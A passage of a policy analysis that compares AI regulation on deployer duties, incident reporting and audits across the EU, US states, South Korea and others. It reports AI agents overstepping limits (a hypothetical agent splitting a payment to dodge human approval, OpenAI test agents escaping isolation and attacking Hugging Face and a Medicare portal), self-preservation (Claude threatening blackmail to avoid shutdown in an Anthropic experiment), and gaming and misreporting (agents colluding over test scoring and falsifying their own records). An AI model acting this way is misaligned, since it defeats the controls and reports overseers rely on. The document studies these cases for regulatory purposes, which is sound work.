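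### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk system without becoming its provider:

- It must use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- It must monitor how the system works and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure that the data suit the purpose.
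- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

Some deployers, such as public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start.

Several of these duties depend on the provider's work. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that a person can interrupt it, for example with a stop button, and the deployer must have someone ready to do so. If the instructions are vague or the system logs too little, even a conscientious deployer is limited in how well it can carry out these duties.

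Human oversight also takes time. If one employee has to check 2,000 rankings of job applicants in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. The employer may have chosen someone competent and given her full authority to overrule the system, but at that speed she will mostly approve what it suggests. Article 26 sets no maximum workload, so an inspector would have to argue that 14 seconds is too short for real oversight.

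Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They are among the postponed high-risk rules, which start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Model developers will therefore have had duties for 28 months before the first deployers of high-risk systems have theirs.

Until then, one general duty covers nearly all professional use. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The Omnibus reduced this to a duty to take measures that help staff develop that understanding. According to the Council of the EU, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. A company could now probably comply by offering a short course, even if its staff learned little from it.

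### Private users

The Act requires almost nothing of people who use AI for private purposes. Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations. A self-employed decorator is a deployer when she lets an agent send her invoices, but not when she uses the same agent to plan a holiday.

This makes sense under all three principles, because a private user has little control over how a model behaves, can rarely foresee its failures and gains little from any one use. Officials also could not inspect millions of homes, and few people would want them to. The Act instead makes providers of high-risk systems plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including predictable human behaviour that goes against the instructions.

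Private users must still follow other rules. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries. Ordinary law on fraud, hacking and negligence applies whether or not the person used AI. The ban on intimate images does not appear to cover private individuals, because its provision on use is addressed to deployers, but the Council's text notes that the same conduct may be a crime under other rules.

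A company can enforce its terms of use only while it controls access to the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and leaves it running as an agent on a home computer, with access to a credit card, has no account that the company can suspend. If the agent then causes damage, a court may find the person negligent, but no authority would have had a reason to check beforehand. For this kind of use, the developer's decision to publish the weights was probably the last point at which the AI Act could reduce the risk.

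### Korea's single category

South Korea's AI Framework Act and its 2026 enforcement decree impose duties, including assessing and managing risk, on "AI business operators", a single category that, according to Schwab and colleagues, covers both developers and deployers. Like the EU, South Korea uses a technical threshold or official designation to bring some models under the law, but it also considers how people use them.

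With a single category, a company can't avoid a duty by arguing that it belongs to another group. But if a developer and its customer both have to manage the same risk, each may leave it to the other. The EU's separate lists make it clearer who is to blame, though they leave gaps between the roles.

"Deployer" may also be too broad a word for the Korean category. The statute covers companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services. A factory that bought an AI agent only for its own bookkeeping would do neither, so it would probably count as a user with no duties, although it would be a deployer in the EU.

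The Korean law does not name catastrophic risks such as loss of control. Schwab and colleagues classify its risk-assessment duties under broader headings, including critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. An operator could therefore comply without testing whether its model resists shutdown, unless officials interpret one of those headings to cover that risk.

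### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Most governments outside the United States and China have to regulate models that foreign companies built. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statutes and guidance for rules relevant to general-purpose AI, and rejected summaries and press reports as sources. They found 101 relevant documents and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each country.

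Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules in at least three of the areas. Overall, 22% of provisions were in binding law, but only six of the 136 evaluation provisions were, or about 4%. Ninety of the 136 let the organisation assess itself. Evaluation provisions named deployers slightly more often than providers, 43 times compared with 40.

South Korea may be an exception to the paper's conclusion that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The paper's detailed findings also list Article 30 of the Korean law as binding on the company that built the model. However, Article 30 is about verification and certification, and appears to require operators only to try to obtain them, which might explain the difference.

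The percentages measure how much text is binding, not how well it protects anyone, because one record can stand for a strict duty or a mild one. The researchers also took much of their framework from the AI Act, and acknowledge that this partly explains why the EU covers that framework most completely. But the contrast in evaluation is too large for this to be the only reason, since most of the other rules are guidance, strategies or bills.

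Only four of the evaluation provisions call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in a framework that government agencies in New South Wales must use, and one is in India's voluntary guidelines. The New South Wales tests cover whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. An agency can test shutdown on its own, but it has no good way to find out whether a purchased model is inclined to deceive.

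### An agent with access to the payment system

An example makes the gaps easier to see. Suppose a software firm called Tally sells an accounting agent built on Heron. Marram, a furniture maker, connects the agent to its bank account and tells it to pay every approved supplier by Friday. Marram requires a bookkeeper to approve any payment above €10,000. On Thursday evening, while the bookkeeper is away, the agent splits a €48,000 invoice into five payments of €9,600 and sends them all.

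The supplier was genuine, so Marram lost nothing this time. But the agent got around a human control to finish its task, and it could do the same with a forged invoice.

| Party | What it knows | What it can stop | What it owes under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | How it trained Heron, and how often Heron got around controls in tests | The behaviour, by retraining Heron; all access through its own servers | Management of systemic risk; information for Tally under Article 53(1)(b) |
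| Tally | The agent's instructions, tools and surrounding software | The agent's ability to split invoices, for all Tally's customers | Measures to support AI literacy; a design that tells people they are dealing with AI |
| Marram | Its suppliers, approval rules and normal payments | The agent's access to the bank | Measures to support AI literacy |
| The bookkeeper | What the agent did today | Any payment that reaches her for approval | Nothing |

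Marram has so few duties because its agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, and paying suppliers is not one of them. The duties to assign oversight, keep logs and suspend use wouldn't apply even after December 2027, although the agent can empty the company's account. If Marram let the agent decide which private customers could buy furniture on credit, the system would probably become high-risk and Marram would become its provider. The Act therefore treats a decision about one customer's credit as more sensitive than control of the company's whole account. This is defensible as protection for consumers, who can't set the agent's permissions, but it does little about loss of control.

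If Marram had built the agent itself, it would have the duties listed in Tally's row of the table. Heron's developer would have to give Marram the Annex XII information directly, but Marram would need staff who could understand and use it.

Marram has its own reasons to be careful, since the money is its own. The most useful precaution is a daily limit that the bank enforces, because an agent can ignore an instruction but can't change the bank's software. With a limit of €20,000 a day, two of the five payments would have gone through and the bank would have refused the third. The most Marram could lose is

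daily limit × days until somebody notices

or €100,000 if the bookkeeper returns after five days. A limit on single payments, which was all Marram had, puts no ceiling on the total.

These precautions protect Marram better than they protect everyone else. If 10,000 companies use agents built on Heron and a new version of Heron starts splitting invoices, each company sees only a few odd payments. Even if every company set the same limit as Marram, the agents could send €192 million in the first evening. Tally or Heron's developer might notice the pattern, but no deployer could see it from its own accounts.

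### Which measures belong to whom

Deployers are in the best position to set permissions. An Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe shows how much can depend on those permissions. In a simulated company, Claude had a broad goal to promote and access to internal emails. It read that managers planned to shut it down, found unrelated personal information in the emails, and threatened to disclose that information unless they cancelled the shutdown. A real deployer could have withheld the emails, which gave the model both a reason to act and the means to do so, but only the developer could have changed its willingness to use blackmail. Because the experiment was artificial, it doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

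A deployer can also require human approval before an agent takes an irreversible action. India's guidelines recommend this for critical actions. Approval works best if the agent cannot alter or bypass it. The reviewer should also see related actions together, since Marram's bookkeeper might have approved five separate payments without noticing that they belonged to one invoice.

Deployers can shut down their own copies of an agent by cancelling its passwords, cutting its network connection and ending the program. They should order these steps so that the agent has no access it can use during the shutdown, and practise them in advance. They can't shut down other customers' copies, and a company that has dismissed its bookkeepers may be reluctant to switch off the agent that does their work. A law could reasonably require any organisation that gives an agent power over money, infrastructure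 or safety equipment to set external limits on the agent, name a person who can stop it and keep a manual alternative. That duty would depend on the agent's permissions, so it would cover Marram even though Annex III does not.

Only the developer can change the model's tendencies through training, test versions without safeguards, examine the model's internal calculations, protect the weights from theft, or withdraw a hosted model from every customer at once. A deployer can ask for evidence that the developer has done this work, and a large buyer such as a government can insist on it in a contract. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, requires suppliers to verify their systems again after a major model update. Marram lacks that bargaining power, so it depends on the law to make the developer do the work.

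Deployers' precautions offer no protection when a developer uses its own model internally to build the next one, because there is no outside customer to take them. The same company trains the model, sets its permissions and decides when to switch it off.

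## How do authorities learn that something has gone wrong?

A risk assessment is a prediction and can be wrong. When the fictional developer of Heron released its model, it assured the AI Office that customers who had not passed its checks could get only limited help with hacking. If a criminal gang then got far more help than that, officials would want to know why. The tests might have missed something or a safeguard might have failed, and other developers might have made the same mistake. A duty to report incidents requires the company to give officials evidence that its own assessment was wrong.

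Legislators have to decide which events companies must report. If the law covers only serious harm, companies can easily tell when they must report, but officials learn of problems late. If it also covers dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody, officials learn earlier but may receive thousands of trivial reports.

### What developers must report, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act's row in this table describes the July bill because, according to Broadband Breakfast, only a summary of the revised version was public as of 29 November.

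| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
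| Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Access to or theft of model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
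| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A list modelled on California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | California's four categories, without the injury requirement for weights and loss of control | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce; for the 24-hour report, law enforcement |

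The California and federal rules on deception are nearly identical. Both apply only when a model has used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They exclude deception during a test designed to elicit it.

Reporting deadlines start at different moments. Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and in California it starts when the company discovers the incident. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, it starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Because all three depend on what the company knows, a company that rarely reads its logs could delay them.

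The reports also differ in depth. In California, a company gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. If the company learns more later, it may amend the report, but doesn't have to, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Under the Code, a company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The European approach is better for finding out why an assessment was wrong, since a company rarely knows the cause of a failure in the first week.

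A separate federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report an incident, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would also have to report dangerous capabilities, so officials could learn of a problem before it led to an incident. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

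### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents being tested left their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

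METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Some also falsified the records of their own activity.

An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the work. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part.

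OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the break-in. If it became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach expired on 25 July. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for a late report, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

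### Was it a "serious incident"?

OpenAI reported the break-in, but the AI Act may not have required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that the break-in fits the Act's definition of a serious incident badly. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

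The definition fits general-purpose models poorly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as a tool for sorting job applications. They added the rules for those models after the release of ChatGPT and reused the definition without adapting it.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that interpret the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, such as "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks". The mention of self-exfiltration suggests that the Commission meant to include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since a model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker, but the wording could be read more narrowly. The Code is clearer, because it requires signatories to report a serious breach if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it.

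LawAI defends this approach as a purposive reading, which interprets a rule in light of its purpose. Incident reports exist to inform officials about systemic risks that only the developer can observe. Large-scale cyberattack is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so it would be odd if a company did not have to report such an attack when one happened. The EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's objectives and context as well as its wording. LawAI also gives weight to the Code because independent experts and many other groups helped draft it.

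The case for a narrow reading starts with the Act's list of four kinds of harm, which does not include cybersecurity breaches. Article 55 contains a separate duty to keep models secure, so the legislators were thinking about security and could have added breaches to the list. Neither the guidelines nor the Code can amend the Act. Companies can also be fined for failing to report, so they should be able to tell from the law itself when they have to.

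A court could accept either the narrow reading, which fits the Act's wording better, or the purposive reading, which makes more sense of the duty. The dispute matters less for OpenAI, because it signed the Code and so promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Meta made no such promise, so if its agents broke into another company's systems, Meta could argue from the text of the Act alone that it had nothing to report.

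Even under the Commission's interpretation, somebody has to decide whether a breach is "serious". LawAI cites the number of agents, their escape from isolation and the falsified records as evidence of seriousness. These are sensible signs of a dangerous model, but they describe the agents' behaviour, not the damage they did. A company that usually judges breaches by stolen data or repair costs could reach a different conclusion.

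Some evidence suggests that companies take a narrower view. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, though OpenAI may simply have judged the event less serious.

LawAI wants the AI Office to settle the question in new guidelines, which would be quick. But the guidelines would not bind the courts, so a company could still defend the narrow reading. Amending Article 3 would take longer but would end the dispute.

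### A report about a model that was never for sale

The AI Act may not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. If the internal model alone had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not require a report.

Sol's involvement makes that argument harder to make. LawAI reasons that the reporting duty applies even if the covered model was not the main cause, since both the Act and the Code include incidents that a model "indirectly" led to. Once Sol brings the incident within the Act, the report has to cover the internal model too, because a report that omitted the main attacker would not contain the "relevant information". However, OpenAI released Sol after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so a lawyer could dispute whether the model was on the market at the relevant time.

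OpenAI isn't exempt from the Act just because the agents were being tested, with weaker safeguards than customers would get. The Act requires developers to run adversarial tests, so it would be strange if it didn't cover accidents during those tests.

Whether a developer must report an incident still depends partly on chance. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the internal model, or finished it a week before Sol's release, the danger would have been the same, but the legal duty to report would have been much more doubtful. LawAI proposes that developers should also report incidents with purely internal models if these have a substantial impact in the EU, but it is unsure whether the current Act can support this.

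### The same event under American law

The break-in doesn't fall under any of the first three categories in California's SB 53. One covers theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to injury, but nothing public suggests that the agents stole any, and nobody was injured. The loss-of-control category also requires an injury, so it doesn't apply either, although agents that leave their test environment and attack another company are a clear example of loss of control. The remaining category requires catastrophic harm, and the damage was far below that level.

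The fourth category, deception, is more likely to apply. Agents that falsify their records are using deceptive techniques against their developer's monitoring. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would also have to conclude that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Engineers could disagree about that, because hundreds of agents cooperated against their instructions, but they seemed to be seeking information about a test score and hurt nobody. LawAI doubts that a developer can make this judgement with confidence.

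SB 53 requires reports only of incidents with frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it has not been publicly confirmed that the internal model exceeded that threshold. California only encourages reports about smaller models. LawAI would instead require frontier developers to report qualifying incidents with any of their general-purpose models. This would also keep the duty from covering fewer models as training methods improve.

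Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the break-in would probably be reportable as a loss of control, because the bill does not require an injury. OpenAI could object that the bill does not define the term and that the company stopped the agents once it noticed them, but this objection would be weak because the company did not know for at least a week that its agents had attacked anyone. The bill's compute threshold would still apply.

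If each rule had been in force and had covered the event, OpenAI's reporting deadline, counted from 20 July, would have been 23 July under the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, 27 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act, and 4 August in California.

California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. LawAI suggests requiring companies to report certain observable events, whether or not they cause harm. These include an autonomous cyberattack by a model and any circumvention of its developer's controls. The break-in would qualify as both, and nobody would need to estimate catastrophic risk first.

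### The Australian Medicare portal

In a second case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, reportedly on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The exact day in August matters because the deadlines run from the day the company finds out. OpenAI waited 40 days if it found out on 1 August, and 10 days if it found out on 31 August.

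| Deadline | Last day if OpenAI knew on 1 August | Last day if it knew on 31 August | Would 10 September have been in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act) | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| 5 days (Code, cybersecurity breach) | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 8 August | 7 September | No |
| 15 days (California) | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI knew on 26 August or later |

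These dates show that the notice was slow, but they don't show that OpenAI broke a law. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the two federal bills had not passed. SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to a health portal only if it injured someone or involved the kind of deception the statute describes. The Code's five-day limit would apply if the access was a serious cybersecurity breach. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it reported the case to the AI Office. The EU AI Act's harm categories fit this case no better than they fit the Hugging Face case. Access to patients' records might infringe fundamental rights, but EU law may not protect patients in Australia.

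The notice also went to the portal's owner. The deadlines in the table all apply to reports to a regulator or another authority in the developer's own market, so a company could report correctly in Brussels or Sacramento and leave the victim unaware. Article 78(5) of the Act lets the EU share information with regulators in other countries, but that may be too slow for a hospital or health ministry that needs to close a security hole within hours. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require faster notice to victims. A direct duty for developers to warn the victims of attacks by their own agents would be simple to draft, and it would be hard to argue against.

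### Near misses and small incidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose Heron disables a monitoring program overnight and an engineer happens to notice in the morning. The cause is the same as it would be in a disaster, so officials could learn nearly as much from it before anyone is hurt.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found that neither law requires companies to report near misses, has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or makes an incident reportable because its effects would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in other countries' rules, so the problem isn't specific to places that host frontier developers.

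The accounting agents from the previous section show why it matters to add up losses across incidents. The agents could send out €192 million in one evening, which is below California's $1 billion threshold, and that threshold applies only to a single incident. Even if Heron's developer noticed the pattern, it would not have to report it to the state.

The theft of model weights illustrates the third gap. A thief may keep a copy for years before using it, and no developer can get every copy back. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only when somebody dies or is injured, and by then the report can do little good. The FRONTIER Act avoids this delay by making the theft itself reportable.

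Under the Code, a company that reports a serious incident must include related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses, but near misses alone don't trigger a report. LawAI argues that a near miss should be reportable in Europe if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk. For California, it proposes that developers report near misses, and any other event that in their own opinion bears materially on public safety. Relying on the developer's opinion means that nobody is penalised for misjudging a vague standard, but a company that wanted to report little could avoid putting such an opinion in writing.

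### Too many reports

The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Schwab and colleagues note that agents took nineteen unsanctioned actions over the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs, all of them in ten runs. At that rate, a developer that made 50,000 similar runs in a year would expect about 7,800 such actions. If an official spent an hour on each, one developer's reports would occupy nearly five people full time, and most would probably concern something trivial.

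LawAI's proposed list for California would make every circumvention of a developer's controls reportable, however minor. Companies would then either flood the state with reports or decide for themselves which incidents were serious enough to report, which would bring back the judgement that the list was meant to remove.

A legislator could instead require an individual report when a model affects somebody outside the company, gets hold of model weights or disables monitoring, and a quarterly count of all other incidents. Officials would see a sudden rise in the count without reading thousands of descriptions. But the counts would depend on how hard each company looks for incidents, so companies with better monitoring would appear to have worse models. SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk have a similar problem. As LawAI points out, a company can limit what the state learns by assessing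 its risks less thoroughly. LawAI therefore wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and an inspector could check those procedures separately.

### Who gets to read them

Incident reports can contain details that would help an attacker, so some secrecy is necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, only federal staff with a specific need and state attorneys general who had asked for the reports could read them. Congress and the President would get an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2028. California also produces an annual summary for the public. In either case, anonymity would do little to hide which companies were involved. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the federal bill, puts the number of companies in the bill's top tier at roughly five, and most readers could guess which of them had an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

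Too much secrecy also causes problems. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the break-in with silence. Outsiders could not tell whether the AI Office had a report and was questioning OpenAI about it. Secrecy can also keep warnings from those who need them. California may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, but not to another developer whose models have the same flaw. LawAI suggests sending confidential alerts to exposed developers, which would fix this without publishing anything useful to criminals.

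### Evidence against oneself

A developer that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. If Alder, the invented company with the strict framework, reports that its model disabled monitoring after failing Alder's own limit, California's attorney general learns that Alder broke its framework. Reporting that a model broke into a computer system is riskier still, because LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case for applying the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to attacks by AI agents, although courts would face hard questions about intent.

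Companies have limited protection against incriminating themselves. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it can lead an official to other evidence. American corporations cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to hand over facts and documents but not to admit an infringement.

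LawAI suggests borrowing aviation's safe harbour, which protects people from sanctions if they report certain mistakes. The American version covers inadvertent violations and excludes crimes and accidents. AI would need a similar limit, or a company could excuse reckless testing by reporting it afterwards. LawAI also offers a milder option, in which the Commission would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and monitor them rather than punish them.

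The size of the penalties matters as well. Suppose a report would certainly lead to a fine *F* for the underlying violation. If the company stays silent, officials find out with probability *q* and impose a further fine *S* for the silence. A company that cares only about fines will report if

*F* < *q* × (*F* + *S*)

If both fines are $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation, the company will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is more than 50%. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so 30 days of silence could lead to fines of up to $30 million. Reporting would then be cheaper even if the chance of discovery were only about 3.3%. In practice, companies also worry about their reputation and their staff. An employee who can safely go to the authorities raises the chance of discovery, *q*, at less expense than any inspector.

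## Who checks compliance, and what can they order?

Officials learn from incident reports only about events that a developer has noticed and chosen to report. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some escaped AI agents from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Someone other than the developer therefore has to check whether it manages its risks, and someone needs the power to act if it doesn't.

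### What each checker can see

The developer's own staff can see the most. They can read the training data, the logs and their colleagues' messages, and they can repeat any test on any version of the model. But they work for a company that loses money when a release is delayed.

A private auditor or evaluator has less to gain from the release than the developer does, but can examine only what the law or its contract allows. For example, it may get a week of access to the model and documents that the developer selected.

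Officials can demand documents that a contractor could only ask for. They can compare several developers' results, and they hear from employees and customers who might not trust a firm the developer pays. Security agencies also know things about foreign attackers that no private tester can find out. However, officials usually get involved after the important decisions have been made, and they start from the developer's own records.

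### Checking the plan or testing the model

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised in its safety framework. A model evaluation tests what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. A company can follow its framework and still have a model that fails the evaluation, or break its framework and have a model that passes.

Birch, the invented company with the vague framework, could use its model even after the model had tried to disable monitoring. An auditor would ask for the minutes of the managers' meeting, find them in order and pass the company. An evaluator would run the model in a new environment, see it try to disable monitoring again and report that the model isn't safe to use.

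Audits have an advantage, though, because an auditor can usually find out whether a meeting took place or a test was run, while evaluators often can't be sure what their tests measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know.

A good audit also makes the developer's own tests more trustworthy. Suppose Alder, the company with the strict framework, reports one attempt in 500 trials. An auditor with access to the computing logs could discover that Alder ran four sets of 500 trials and reported the best one, which an outside evaluator who tested only the final model would miss.

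### Who hires the outsider

Illinois has the first American law that requires an outside audit, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to verification.

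The Illinois auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so Birch would pass the audit.

The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of check. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough, and could see unredacted records at any time, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The June draft relied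 on compliance audits every six months instead of continuous assessment, and gave auditors full access to records, staff and systems, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier would need a federal licence. To get one, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems. It would also give them a reason to protect themselves by recommending every conceivable remedy, and a developer could miss the most important one in a long list.

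California legislators have proposed two other arrangements. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers who volunteered. The bill would give developers a reason to seek an assessment. AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that also accepts reports of misconduct, making it easier to identify bad auditors. Neither bill would by itself require a frontier developer to undergo an assessment.

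The European Code of Practice requires developers to have outside evaluators test the model, but developers select the evaluators, who don't need a licence. A developer may go without them if it starts looking early and cannot find anyone qualified. This exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a company in a hurry could use it after only a brief search.

| Scheme | What the outsider checks | Who chooses the outsider | When |
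|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The model | Developer | Before release, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer followed its framework | Developer | Yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July), audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | Developer | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act (July), verification | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Developer, from licensed organisations | Continuously |
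| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Whether the developer meets the certifier's standards | Developer, from approved bodies | If the developer volunteers |

In all five schemes, the developer chooses who checks its compliance and normally pays them. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows a developer to pay its auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other.

### Does a pass protect the developer?

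SB 813 offered the most protection, as it would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Supporters can argue that companies will not voluntarily open their records without getting something in return. But if the certifier makes a mistake, an injured person may lose her case because of an examination she had no part in. A fairer rule would protect the developer only against claims about risks the certifier had examined, and only if the developer had withheld nothing.

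The other schemes give developers less legal protection. A positive evaluation under the Code helps a developer justify its decision to proceed, but the Commission can still disagree. The section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no immunity for a company that passes. In Illinois, private individuals can't sue under SB 315, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In such a case, Birch would present its clean audit as evidence of care, and the plaintiff would reply that the plan was weak and the auditor had confirmed only that Birch followed it.

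### The EU's powers, step by step

Before August 2026, European officials could examine an unreleased model only if the company agreed. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic faced pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said officials would make sure they got access, if needed, once their powers began.

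Those powers began on 2 August.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require risk mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For mitigation, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
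| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Suppose Tally, the firm that sells an accounting agent built on Heron, suspects that Heron's developer knew the model tends to get around controls. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2), according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The Commission could then demand the developer's test records. Article 91 lets it ask for any information it needs to assess compliance, and the developer remains responsible if its lawyers give a misleading answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

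If the records are inconclusive, officials can test Heron. They can demand access through an interface or to the source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing, an option also mentioned in a recital of the Act (SpringLex, 2024). If Heron keeps splitting invoices in these tests, the Commission could require better safeguards or take the model off the European market. The developer could avoid a formal order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

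The Commission can also fine a company before the end of this process for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model.

Withdrawing a model from the European market is a limited remedy for loss of control, because the company could still use the model for its own research in California.

### What the Commission has done so far

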